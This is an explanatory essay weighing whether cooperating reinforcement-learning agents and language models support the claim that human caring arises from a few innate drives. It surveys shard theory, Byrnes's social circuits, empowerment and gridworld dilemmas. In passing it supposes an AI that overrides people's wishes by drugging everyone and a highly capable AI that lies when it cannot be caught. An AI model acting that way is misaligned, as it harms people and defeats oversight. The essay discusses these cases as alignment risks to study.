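# Do cooperating artificial agents show that human caring grows from a few simple drives?

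## The dispute about human values and the experiments brought to it

The compact generator hypothesis is the claim that a short list of innate drives, together with general learning, is enough to produce humanlike values, including care for other people. An innate drive is a built-in source of reward or punishment, such as relief from hunger. The hypothesis matters to psychology and neuroscience, and to the design of artificial intelligence, because engineers could hope to reproduce human values from a short list of drives. Some researchers see support for it in experiments where small artificial agents, or language models, learn to share and cooperate.

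The best-known statement of the opposing view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. His essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) notes that natural selection favors whatever leaves more copies of a gene, yet no human brain has that as its goal, and nobody had formulated it before the twentieth century. Yudkowsky argues that because animals could not reason about reproduction, evolution gave them rewards for things that tended to accompany it, such as sweet and fatty food, sex, strong alliances, helping siblings and discovering truths. The rewards stayed when circumstances changed, which is why people enjoy chocolate and use contraception. Human values on this account are "a thousand shards of desire", left over from a particular history. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky added that losing one piece can ruin the whole. A mind with almost every human value except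 boredom might replay a single highly optimized experience forever. In his view, no capable mind would arrive at human boredom by itself, because most possible optimizers would explore only as far as exploring was useful and then repeat the best option they had found. His entry *Complexity of value* states the thesis in terms of information. An AI needs a large amount of data in its preferences if it is to do the right things without looking further at humans.

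Other writers accept that adult values are intricate but deny that the intricacy had to be in the genes. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed one such account, shard theory, in 2022. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research center where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward circuitry. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke, and makes them more likely in similar situations. After enough such occasions, the person has a lasting inclination toward friendship, though no gene describes it. Shard theorists also doubt that the genome could encode such values directly, because it has to shape the brain before the brain has any concept of a friend or of death and cannot specify in advance where those concepts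 will form. They argue that the genome can wire up cruder signals, from which values develop through experience.

The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest. In Yudkowsky's own account, evolution works through reward signals and learning. An apple tastes good, and the animal has to learn how to get more apples. The two sides disagree about how long the list of rewards is, how specific the rewards are, and how much of a value like caring would come back if one started again from a short list. The complexity thesis concerns preferences that a designer writes down in advance, so it does not by itself rule out a small set of starting drives developing into complicated values through life among people. Researchers cannot test this by raising a child without half of the usual drives, but they can choose the drives of artificial agents.

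### Learning from reward

Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, without being told which actions are correct. The program is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is its environment. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a cycle in which the agent picks an action, the environment sends back an observation, and the agent updates its internal state and picks again. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns its state into an action. The *reward function* assigns a number to what happens to the agent, and training changes the policy to raise the total. An *episode* is one run of the game, from the start to a time limit or a goal.

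Q-learning is one common way of doing this. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward it can expect from now on if it takes action a in situation s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. α sets the size of the correction, and γ discounts future rewards. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) used this method with a neural network to hold the estimates and a default γ of 0.99 per step. With this γ, an apple a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now, and an apple five hundred steps away for less than 0.01. Slow damage therefore has little effect on what such an agent learns.

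The points an agent scores in the game are its extrinsic reward. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) describes how a designer can add an *intrinsic reward*, a term that belongs to the agent itself, so that the agent learns from the sum of the two. A survey, *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), distinguishes an event in the world, such as eating an apple, from the reward, which is a signal inside the agent. People compare intrinsic rewards to innate drives because an animal also needs an internal process to turn food into satisfaction, and evolution put that process there before the animal learned anything. An intrinsic reward that depends on how other agents are doing is called a social preference term. A learner is called *selfish* if its reward counts only its own points, which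 implies nothing about its attitude.

### From the prisoner's dilemma to sequential dilemmas

Cooperation is only interesting where it costs something. The standard small example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. With the usual payoffs (the row player's first) it looks like this:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
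|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects scores 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Leibo and colleagues call the first reason to defect greed and the second fear.

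They also object that real cooperation is rarely a single choice. It extends over time and comes in degrees, and people have to act on partial information and learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. So they moved the dilemma into *gridworlds*, small computer worlds made of squares, like a board game. Their agents could step in four directions, turn left or right, fire a beam or stand still, and they saw only part of the map. In Guo, Shi and colleagues' *SocialJax* (2025), a more recent set of such games, each agent sees an 11-by-11 grid of numbers, with a different number for each kind of object.

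A game of this sort is a *sequential social dilemma* when the returns from playing cooperating and defecting policies against one another satisfy the same kind of inequalities as the table above. Leibo and colleagues tested for this by training agents under conditions that produced more and less cooperative policies, then pairing them up and estimating the four payoffs from their scores. In Gathering, one of their two games, two agents collect apples, and either can remove the other from the game for a while by hitting it twice with the beam. The agents learned to use the beam often when apples were slow to return and hits removed a rival for a long time, and much less when apples were plentiful. In the other game, Wolfpack, two agents hunt a prey and earn more if both are nearby when it is captured. The agents hunted together more when the rewards for a joint capture were larger.

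All these agents were selfish learners, and changing the supply of apples was enough to move them between peace and conflict. An observer can therefore infer little from a pair's peaceful behavior about whether either agent's reward includes the other's welfare. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering, where the difficult skill is aiming at a rival, and more cooperative in Wolfpack, where the difficult skill is coordinating the hunt. Agents that discounted the future less defected more readily in both games, which counts against the idea that patience alone brings cooperation.

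### Clean Up and Commons Harvest

Two gridworld dilemmas turn up again and again in this literature. Both pay one point per apple.

In Clean Up, apples grow in an orchard, and they grow more slowly as pollution builds up in a nearby river. In the seven-player version used in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), growth stops once pollution reaches 40%. Agents can clean the river, but they get no reward for it, and cleaning works only at short range, so a cleaner has to leave the orchard while the others eat. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), each episode starts with pollution just past the level at which growth stops, so no apples appear until somebody has cleaned. An agent gets more reward by staying in the orchard if enough others clean, but if they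 all stay there, none of them gets any.

Commons Harvest requires restraint rather than cleaning. It descends from a game in Perolat and colleagues' *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). The chance that an eaten apple grows back depends on how many apples remain nearby. In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a widely used collection of these games, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues give the chance per step as 0.025 with three or more apples nearby, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one, and zero with none. The average wait is therefore 40, 200 or 1,000 steps, and a patch whose last apple is gone never regrows. An agent alone on the map has no reason to take that last apple until near the end of the episode, but an agent in a group does, because another may take it first. McKee and colleagues, in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive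 reinforcement learning* (2020), call these last ones "endangered apples". A group that leaves them alone can go on harvesting indefinitely, but this works only if every agent holds back.

The temptation grows with the size of the group. Suppose that eating an apple now prevents three later apples from growing, and that the players would have shared those three evenly. With two players, the eater gains 1 and loses 1.5. With seven, the eater still gains 1 but loses only about 0.43, and the other six lose the rest. Willis and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained selfish learners in steadily larger groups. With two to four players, the agents kept the orchard going in all five training runs. With five to seven, they stripped the patches early and nothing grew back.

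Selfish learners usually do badly in both games. The simpler selfish agents that Hughes and colleagues ran for comparison failed to reach a good outcome for the group in either game. Willis and colleagues took agents that had only played alone, put them in groups of seven and rewarded each for its own apples. These agents did not settle into cooperation in either game. In Guo and colleagues' count of river tiles cleaned, selfish learners scored 9.28, while agents that each received the group's total reward scored 109.54. In an open-map version of Commons Harvest, the selfish learners left 0.91 apples standing and the agents with the shared reward left 23.68.

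In a more dramatic comparison, the same paper reports results from Clean Up with an added reward term. The collective return (the sum of what all agents collect) was 0.02 at the term's "individualistic" setting and 1,410.53 at its "altruistic" setting. But the individualistic setting penalizes an agent whenever the others earn anything, so those agents were worse than selfish. The gap therefore overstates how much ordinary selfishness reduces the collective return.

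Selfish agents do not always fail completely. In one recording from Willis and colleagues' Clean Up runs, three selfish agents clean the river at the start, leave for the orchard as soon as apples appear, and return only when apples stop appearing. They clean because they too run out of apples. A selfish group can therefore do some of the work that an observer might attribute to public spirit.

### Language models

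A second group of experiments starts from language models, which have already been trained before they play the games. In *pretraining*, a neural network goes through an enormous body of human text, repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the network slightly to make what actually came next more probable. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a pretrained model. Researchers can show it examples of the answers they want, or let it act, score the results and make the high-scoring behavior more likely, which is reinforcement learning again. Fine-tuning normally takes far less data than pretraining, and the model keeps much of what it learned before.

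*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), a post presented as speculative and probably wrong in many details, proposes that human values are primarily linguistic concepts, learned mostly through language and tied to behavior partly by low-level rewards. If so, language models are better subjects for these experiments than gridworld agents, which have no language from which to learn values. But a language model's training text is full of people keeping promises, feeling guilty and looking after the sick. When such a model cooperates after fine-tuning, the cause may be the new reward, the training text or both.

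Suppose a researcher gives seven gridworld agents an extra reward term for the welfare of the others, and the agents keep a river clean. Supporters of the compact generator hypothesis can fairly point out that nobody programmed the cleaning. The agents learned it from that reward and a general learning rule, much as supporters think people develop caring from a few drives and a childhood. A skeptic can reply that the researcher chose the reward term knowing what it was for, and that keeping a river clean is very different from sitting up with a sick friend. The two sides disagree about what the agents' cooperation shows about where human caring comes from.

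## What the compact generator hypothesis claims

The statement that human values come from a few simple drives can mean at least four things, which people often run together:

- Compactness: the drives are few, or at least short to write down.
- Sufficiency: together with general learning, the drives are enough to produce care for others.
- Likeness: the resulting care resembles human care in detail, including whom it favors and where it fails.
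- Stability: the care persists in new circumstances, for instance when the one who cares becomes far more powerful than everybody else.

The compact generator hypothesis asserts compactness, sufficiency and likeness, but some of these can hold without the others. A rule that makes other agents' scores count in an agent's own reward is compact, and it may be enough to make agents share apples without producing anything like a human friendship. A thousand separate drives might produce human friendship exactly, but they would not be compact. Stability is a further claim, and it matters most to engineers who want to build on the hypothesis.

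### Measuring compactness

Counting drives is a poor way to measure compactness, because anyone can merge hunger and thirst into one drive to keep the body in order, or split hunger into ten. Description length, the length of the shortest program that specifies something, is a better measure. Write L(D) for the length of the drives, L(A) for the learning algorithm and L(V) for the adult values. The hypothesis then requires that

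L(D) + L(A) ≪ L(V)

where ≪ means "is much smaller than". If the drives took as long to write down as the values, they would explain very little.

This measure also counts the machinery a rule depends on. "Feel good when a friend is happy" takes only seven words because the reader already has the concepts of a friend and of happiness. A newborn has neither, so the program must include whatever identifies friends and their feelings.

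Nobody has measured these lengths. The closest thing to an estimate comes from an exchange between Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute who studies how brain-like AI might acquire good motives, and Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes guesses that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, and reports that Cannell found this reasonable. Three thousand lines of forty characters each would be about as long as a novella.

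Drives and learning are not the only ingredients. A person also has a human body, an upbringing and a culture. Call all of this E. A program that contained the drives, the learning algorithm and a complete record of E could rerun the person's development and print out the values at the end. So, leaving aside chance events in the brain,

L(V) ≤ L(D) + L(A) + L(E) + c

where c is a small constant for joining the parts. If the drives and the algorithm are much shorter than the values, the missing length has to come from E. Anyone who holds the compact generator hypothesis is therefore committed to the view that most of the information in adult values comes from the body and its surroundings.

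It is harder to say whether L(E) should count. In chess, it hardly matters. The program AlphaZero received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and by playing itself it learned the millions of numbers in the network it uses to evaluate positions. The network looks complicated, but the rules, the reward, the learning algorithm and a record of the random choices would be enough to regenerate it. No comparably short description would reproduce a human childhood, which is full of people who already have human values.

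Counting all of E makes the hypothesis fail almost automatically, but counting none of it makes the hypothesis too easy to satisfy, since "copy the values of the people around you" is a very short drive and would pass. It seems fairer to leave the learner's body and world out of the count, and then ask how much human caring that world already contains. A supporter can reply that culture did not come from outside, because earlier people with the same drives made it. That is a good answer for a simulation in which agents start without a culture and develop one, but it doesn't help with a system that starts from a library of human writing.

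### Shard theory and the link to learned concepts

In Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory, most of the length comes from experience. CHAI's summary describes a shard as an influence on decisions that past rewards have formed and certain contexts activate. A friendship shard, for example, is active when friends are around or in mind and mostly inactive during unrelated tasks, such as filling out a tax return. Several shards can be active together and favor different plans. On this view, an adult's values are a collection of such influences, with no single goal behind them. David Udell's overview *Shard Theory* presents the theory as a research program on how an agent's reward schedule relates to the values it learns, in both people and artificial learners.

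Shard theorists call the innate rewards crude but don't claim there are only a few. They allow for a range of evolved nudges, toward friendship and food and away from disgusting things. In their example of the smiling friend, the smile already triggers reward, so some innate circuit must respond to smiles or to something that goes with them. The theory therefore explains how a narrow social reward could widen into friendship, but it does not show that friendship could grow from hunger and a liking for warmth.

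It also leaves open how an innate circuit could respond to a friend. Byrnes treats this as the central difficulty in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex, and a steering part, the hypothalamus and brainstem, where genes lay down specific circuits. The learning part builds its picture of the world from scratch, so its contents carry no labels that the steering part could use. The later preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), gives the example of an insult. A pattern of cortical activity represents being insulted, and the steering part somehow has to react to that pattern. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

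Byrnes's proposed solution starts with crude detectors. The human brainstem may have an innate face detector that responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. When it fires, activity in the cortex usually represents a person. A second circuit learns which cortical activity tends to accompany the detector's firing, and can later trigger the same reaction to the mere thought of a person. Fear of spiders would work the same way. An innate reaction to something small and skittering comes first, and later, hearing that there is a spider behind the chair triggers the same fear. Cannell proposed a similar mechanism, "correlation-guided proxy matching", which Byrnes considers very much on the right track.

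A short list of drives is only plausible with some such mechanism, because a blob detector is easy to specify and a proper detector of persons would be very hard to specify. But a detector this simple makes errors. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes discusses sympathy that reaches too far, as with a teddy bear, and sympathy that fails to reach people, as with slaveholders' indifference to the suffering of slaves. If human caring has these faults, a simulation presented as similar to it should reproduce them.

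### Empowerment and its exceptions

Cannell's version has the shortest core. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he argues that much of the apparent complexity of human values comes from one general drive to keep many options open. Klyubin and colleagues had given this quantity, empowerment, a formal definition in 2005. In one common form it is

empowerment = max I(a ; s′)

Here a is a sequence of actions and s′ is the state of the world some time later. I(a ; s′) is their mutual information, the number of bits that the choice of actions carries about the later state, and the maximum runs over all ways of choosing the actions. In a world without chance, this maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. For example, an agent that can stay where it is or move one square in any of four directions can reach five squares from the middle of an empty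 room (2.32 bits) but only three from a corner (1.58 bits). An agent with this reward will therefore leave the corner. Cannell cites experiments in which such agents moved to the centers of rooms, used keys and escaped predators.

Money, knowledge, health, allies and high status all give a person more options, so Cannell concludes that people do not need a separate innate drive for each. The definition fits on one line, but an agent cannot compute the quantity exactly over long periods and has to approximate it.

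The "almost" in Cannell's title matters for the question of caring, because caring is one of the things that his general drive, empowerment, does not explain. He names sexual attraction as the main exception, along with the mechanisms of empathy, love and altruism that align people with their families and allies. An agent driven only by empowerment would have reason to keep a useful ally, but no reason to look after one who could no longer help it. In his replies to Byrnes, Cannell adds that most of the complexity in linking innate circuits to learned concepts is split about equally between sexual attraction and the instincts that support altruism. So even on the simplest version of the hypothesis, caring takes up a large share of what the genes have to specify.

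Cannell also suggests building altruistic AI by rewarding it for someone else's empowerment. He cites a gridworld test by Franzmeyer and colleagues, in which an assistant with such a reward opened a door for another agent without being given that agent's goals. With a shorter planning horizon, the assistant blocked the other agent's way to keep it out of a tunnel where it would have few options. The test supports the idea that a reward for helping others can be specified briefly. But the designers built in the concern for the other agent, so the test doesn't show whether that concern would have developed from self-interested drives.

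### Four rewards from one circuit

Byrnes thinks that humans have dozens of innate drives, but he traces a large part of social feeling to a single hypothetical circuit. Suppose I see my friend Zoe looking tense. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes that crude detectors trigger a signal that means, roughly, "thinking of a person". For a fraction of a second, this signal turns my attention away from my own bodily sensations. My cortex has learned from my own experience what tension feels like, and it can now apply that knowledge only to Zoe. The innate circuits can read the resulting signal because it is the one that normally reports my own state. This gives them an estimate of how Zoe feels, or at least of how she seems to me to feel.

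What happens next depends on whether the brain has Zoe down as a friend or an enemy, and on how important the encounter seems. Simplified to a formula, the circuit delivers

reward ≈ importance × friend-or-enemy × how pleased the other person seems

The middle term is positive for friends and negative for enemies. The last term is negative when the other person is suffering, so a friend's pain feels bad and an enemy's pain feels good. The product of the first two terms acts as the weight on others, w, which sets how much another's reward counts in one's own. A designer of gridworld agents can set w once and keep it fixed, but in Byrnes's circuit it differs from person to person, changes from moment to moment and can fall below zero. Other innate circuits would have to calculate w, and their length also belongs in L(D). Byrnes only sketches how they would calculate it, for example by moving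 people toward "friend" when good things happen in their company.

The circuit's second switch is whether the other person is thinking about me. It needs no extra parts. The circuit reacts most strongly to events like eye contact or someone coming up and saying hello, and at those moments the other person usually does have me in mind. Learning then attaches the reward to being liked, as well as to the other person's happiness in general. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes uses the two switches to divide the circuit's output into four kinds of reward:

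| | Other person is not thinking about me | Other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy: I want my friends to be happy | Approval: I want my friends to like and admire me |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude: I want my enemies to suffer | Provocation: I want to pick fights with my enemies |

If this is right, compassion, spite, and much of status-seeking and norm-following would share one mechanism, which makes it a good example of compactness. In his later *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes keeps the four rewards but concedes that "unified" is a bit of an exaggeration, since different groups of cells probably handle friends and enemies. He still derives sympathy and approval from the same circuit, but expects separate circuits for play, loneliness, love, lust and the wish to be feared, among others. The evidence for the circuit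 is indirect. Byrnes argues from general neuroscience and everyday experience, does not know where most of the relevant cells are, and in 2024 called his specific examples speculative and "oversimplified at best".

Sympathy reward alone would not amount to human caring, even by Byrnes's account. When a friend suffers, I can relieve my discomfort by helping, but I can also look away, or persuade myself that the friend is fine or deserved it. Byrnes thinks people keep looking partly because they enjoy seeing themselves as compassionate, which he attributes to approval reward, and partly because of anxiety, love and other drives. Sympathy reward also favors making people feel good whether they want it or not. In his example, a powerful AI with only this reward might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. An experiment that adds a single term for the welfare of others therefore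 tests much less than Byrnes's hypothesis.

Byrnes also leaves open whether the complete set of drives would produce humanlike behavior outside human conditions. In the *Notes*, he warns that human social instincts have always operated in a human body and a human culture, at human speed, so we can't assume the same drives would produce the same behavior in an AI. For example, a person considering a lie may imagine being caught and feeling ashamed, but a mind far more capable than everyone around it might have no realistic prospect of being caught. Byrnes argues both sides at length and concludes that pride in being honest can survive such an imbalance of power, but only in certain setups.

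### How much is innate

Byrnes and Cannell disagree about where innate drives stop and learning takes over. *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* uses the taste for landscapes as one test case. Young children from different countries, shown standardized photographs, strongly preferred savannas with trees. Byrnes suspects an innate liking for some simple visual pattern that used to indicate a good habitat, because an animal in the wrong place may die before it learns to leave. Cannell thinks curiosity is enough to explain the preference, since people like views that offer information. Byrnes objects that a river offers almost none to someone who has looked at it for three years. Cannell answers that the light and weather keep changing and that the view suggests a place to explore. They did not settle the question, and Byrnes doubts that evidence about what people hang on their walls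 could settle it.

They disagree in the same way about status. Cannell holds that infants have a general drive to control whatever affects them. This drive first leads them to learn to move their limbs, and later to influence what their parents think, so he sees no need for an innate desire for status. Byrnes strongly believes that this desire exists. He also doubts that a drive for empowerment explains much about infants, because he thinks they cannot work out which actions will leave them with more options later. Cannell replies that infants do learn from some mixture of prediction, information-seeking and empowerment, and cites neuroscience and experiments with artificial networks.

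Byrnes guesses that he would count about 30 innate social reactions where Cannell might count 5. They differ less on length, since both accept that the whole reward function could take thousands of lines. How much depends on getting those lines exactly right may matter more. Some sympathizers of shard theory think that most of us could still get along with a person who had grown up with the innate responses to spiders and to small fluffy animals swapped. Byrnes, however, expects that a thousand different reward functions, given to the same brain-like learner, could produce a thousand wildly different sets of desires. Changing the sign of AlphaZero's reward, for example, would have produced a program that tries to lose. Even a short list of drives can therefore be hard to find, because its length doesn't distinguish it from the wrong lists.

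Critics from behavior genetics regard shard theory as a new version of the blank slate, the idea that upbringing determines nearly everything in the mind. Twin studies compare identical twins with fraternal twins to estimate heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. A 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs found an average heritability of 0.49. The heritability of political values is about 0.4, and researchers have also found heritable differences in moral intuitions, empathy and religiosity. Growing up in the same family usually explains little of the variation.

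These findings are a serious problem for anyone who thinks differences in values come mainly from parenting, but less of a problem for compactness. Heritability concerns differences between people, and a few adjustable drives can produce many of those. In the *Notes*, Byrnes wants to explain personality by innate drives that vary in strength. Setting thirty drives with ten possible strengths each would take only about 100 bits. Mathematical ability is probably heritable too, and nobody thinks the genome contains algebra. The critics also point out that genes build spines and retinas without needing a finished one to copy, and argue that complicated values could evolve the same way. But building a retina doesn't require locating a concept that the brain will only learn years later, which is the difficulty shard theorists and Byrnes have in mind.

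### Values learned through language

Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, holds that people learn their values mostly through language and that innate drives play a much smaller part. Primary rewards such as food and warmth train behavior strongly while they are scarce. Once a person is fed and housed, these rewards do little to guide behavior, and the person instead asks what one *should* do in the situation. The answer comes from a model of the world that consists largely of other people's words.

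Millidge describes two ways these learned concepts could govern behavior. A person can plan directly toward "what a good friend would do", with no reward involved in choosing the plan. The cortex can also feed its judgments back to the brain's reward system, which then treats a concept such as loyalty as rewarding in itself. Because reward spreads between ideas that often occur together, repetition can make a political slogan feel good without any argument for it. Millidge uses the same mechanism to explain why people so often hold the same sets of logically unrelated opinions.

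On this view, the drives may well be short, but almost all of the content of human caring comes from E. Millidge's account therefore conflicts with any version of the compact generator hypothesis that treats the drives as the main source of caring, although both hold that the genome does not contain a list of adult values.

Helping among animals is a difficulty for a mainly linguistic account. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats freed trapped companions, but only those they were friendly toward, and in which rats picked the arm of a maze that benefited another rat. Rats have no language, so some helping must have another source. That source could be very simple, however. Byrnes notes that a rat might just find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. Millidge could accept that and still hold that language is what extends human concern to strangers and to general principles.

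### What a simulation could check

The versions lead to different expectations about artificial agents. Their authors did not write most of these down as experimental predictions, but they follow fairly directly from the accounts:

- Shard theory: agents with crude rewards, and no reward term for another's welfare as such, should acquire lasting inclinations to help, tied to the kinds of situation in which helping once led to reward. Agents with identical reward functions but different histories of reward should end up with different values.
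- Cannell's empowerment view: agents rewarded only for keeping options open should come to seek knowledge, allies and influence without a separate reward for any of them. They should lose interest in a partner who can no longer affect their options, unless the designer adds an altruistic mechanism.
- Byrnes's circuit: agents should help others they have marked as friends and harm those they have marked as enemies, and changing the mark should reverse the behavior. If others are usually attending to the agent when the circuit fires, it should become more interested in approval than in their welfare. Without approval reward, agents should more often avoid the sight of suffering or override what others want. The same circuit in a different body or society may give different results.
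- Millidge's linguistic account: changing the language and culture that agents learn from, with the rewards held fixed, should alter their values more than changing the rewards within one culture. Agents without language may help a familiar partner, but should not arrive at a general principle of concern for others.

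## When a cooperation result counts as evidence

The inference from cooperating agents to human caring is short when written out as an argument:

- Agents with a simple drive and a general learning rule learn to cooperate.
- Therefore, simple drives and general learning can produce humanlike caring.

This does not follow as it stands, because the first line mentions neither people nor caring. The argument needs at least five more premises:

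1. The designers did not already write the concern for others into the reward.
2. A simpler baseline, meaning an agent run in the same task without the drive under study, would not have cooperated too.
3. The behavior extends beyond the conditions in which the agents trained.
4. It holds for far larger learners in richer worlds.
5. It resembles human caring and is not just a high score.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, lists some ways an artificial agent's helpfulness can be trivial. The reward may already include the other agent's welfare, the available actions may favor helping, or the task may be so loosely specified that observers read too much into it. If an agent is rewarded for the group's score and learns to raise it, for example, the experiment mainly shows that the learning algorithm works. Excluding rewards that already include the other's welfare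 still leaves room for a crude social drive, such as shard theory's reward for a friend's smile.

The second premise matters because selfish agents also clean the river in Clean Up when they run out of apples. The third matters because a person who cares about a friend will try to help even in unfamiliar situations, whereas an agent may only have learned when to leave an apple on one map. The fourth matters because a larger learner may behave differently, as it did in both of Leibo and colleagues' games.

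Impressions are a poor way to judge the fifth premise. The philosopher Daniel Dennett discusses a robot called Cog in *Cog as a Thought Experiment* (1995). Its camera eyes, which Dennett calls "unseeing", turned toward anyone who entered the room and followed them. This unsettled even people who knew how the robot worked.

If the five premises were independent and each were 80% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. If any premise were false, the experiment would provide little evidence for the conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true. The following sections test the premises against the experiments.

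### How far a result should move belief

A result is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and it gives the size of the update:

odds after = odds before × P(result if true) / P(result if false)

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. Suppose someone gives the compact generator hypothesis a 30% chance, which is odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. (All percentages here are illustrative.) In an easy experiment, cooperation is 95% likely if the hypothesis is true and 90% likely if it is false. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.06, so observing cooperation multiplies the odds by 1.06, which raises them to about 0.45 and the probability to about 31%. In a demanding experiment, cooperation is 50% likely if the hypothesis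 is true and 5% likely if it is false. The ratio is 10, so observing cooperation raises the probability from 30% to about 81%.

| | Cooperation if true | Cooperation if false | Belief after cooperation | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy experiment** | 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |
| **Demanding experiment** | 50% | 5% | 81% | 18% |

The demanding experiment gives much better support because cooperation would rarely happen in it if the hypothesis were false. This is true even though the hypothesis predicts cooperation only half the time.

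In many gridworlds, agents could easily learn to cooperate even if human caring did not grow from a few simple drives. Whether seven agents learn to clean a river depends on their reward, their learning algorithm and the rules of the game. If the designers have made cleaning worthwhile, a competent learner will probably clean, whatever produced caring in humans. The result is then nearly as likely if the claim about human caring is false as if it is true, so it is almost worthless as evidence about people, however impressive the agents are.

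A failure to cooperate lowers belief in the hypothesis to about 18% in both examples, because failure is roughly twice as likely if the hypothesis is false. But a supporter can reasonably attribute the failure to the toy world, where perhaps the episodes were too short or the agents had no particular individual to become attached to.

The 50% chance of cooperation in the demanding experiment can already include this doubt. Suppose the hypothesis is true and there is an even chance that the world is rich enough for the drives to take effect. If cooperation is 95% likely in a rich enough world and 5% likely otherwise, its overall probability is 50%. A failure still lowers belief in the hypothesis from 30% to 18%, but 95% of that 18% now comes from the possibility that the world was too poor. If everyone had agreed beforehand that the world was rich enough, the same failure would have lowered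 belief in the hypothesis to about 2%.

If a world lacks what the drives need to work, any cooperation in it must have come from something else. Anyone who would blame the world for a failure to cooperate should therefore also discount a success in the same world. It would help if researchers wrote down, before training the agents, what a world must contain for a failure to count as evidence.

### Severe tests

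A likelihood ratio can be large just because the rival hypothesis is weak. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo discusses an example in *Severe Testing* (2025). A white swan is impossible if all swans are black, so seeing one favors the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white over the hypothesis that all are black by an infinite factor. Yet it does almost nothing to rule out that only 30% are white.

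The same thing can happen when researchers compare agents that have a social drive with selfish agents and no others. In the demanding experiment, the 5% has to be the chance of cooperation if the hypothesis is false for any reason. Suppose it could be false in two equally likely ways. If agents seldom cooperate without the right drives, cooperation is 5% likely. If the rules of the game lead almost any learner to cooperate, it is 95% likely. The chance of cooperation if the hypothesis is false is then the average of the two, 50%. That is the same as if the hypothesis were true, so seeing cooperation leaves the belief at 30%.

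Mayo proposes a stricter standard, under which data support a hypothesis only if the hypothesis fits them and would very probably have done worse on the test had it been false. A test that meets the second condition is severe. Mayo's earlier book *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) distinguishes how severely a claim has been tested from how probable it is, since a probable claim may still be "terribly tested" by the data at hand. For example, someone could have good reasons from neuroscience to believe the compact generator hypothesis and still think a gridworld tests it very poorly.

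Severity also depends on how the researchers got their result. Suppose they try 20 versions of the demanding experiment, with different apple supplies and reward settings, and report one that produced cooperation. If the hypothesis is false and the versions are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the hypothesis is true, at least one success is almost certain. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 10 to about 1.6, so the belief rises to only 40% instead of 81%.

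In Mayo's view, likelihood ratios used as tests overlook this problem, because they depend only on how probable the observed data are under the two hypotheses. The calculation just given does account for the problem, and it is itself a likelihood ratio, with "at least one success in 20" as the data. But a reader can make that calculation only if they know about the other 19 versions.

People who build agents have many opportunities for this kind of search. Dennett told a group of roboticists that their field consisted of thought experiments, because when the data are disappointing, "you get to tinker with the robots". He thought it perfectly acceptable to adjust a task's difficulty until something works, since the aim is usually proof of concept.

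### How caring could arise and how it did

A proof of concept shows that something can happen. Philosophers of science distinguish a how-possibly explanation, which describes how something could have arisen, from a how-actually explanation, which describes how it did. *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes* (Bokulich 2014) applies the distinction to simulations that reproduce natural patterns, such as tiger bush, vegetation that grows in stripes in dry country. A simple model may generate very similar stripes, but that alone does not establish that the real stripes form the same way. Bokulich adds that philosophers agree surprisingly little on how to draw the distinction.

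The science journalist John Horgan made a related criticism of research on complex systems in *From Complexity to Perplexity* (1995), in a passage quoted in Rocha's lecture notes *The logical Mechanisms of Life*. Horgan described a "seductive syllogism": simple rules in a computer produce complicated patterns, the world contains complicated patterns, and so simple rules must underlie many of the world's patterns. The argument about human caring has the same form, with drives in place of rules and cooperation in place of patterns. Both arguments fail because quite different causes can produce the same pattern.

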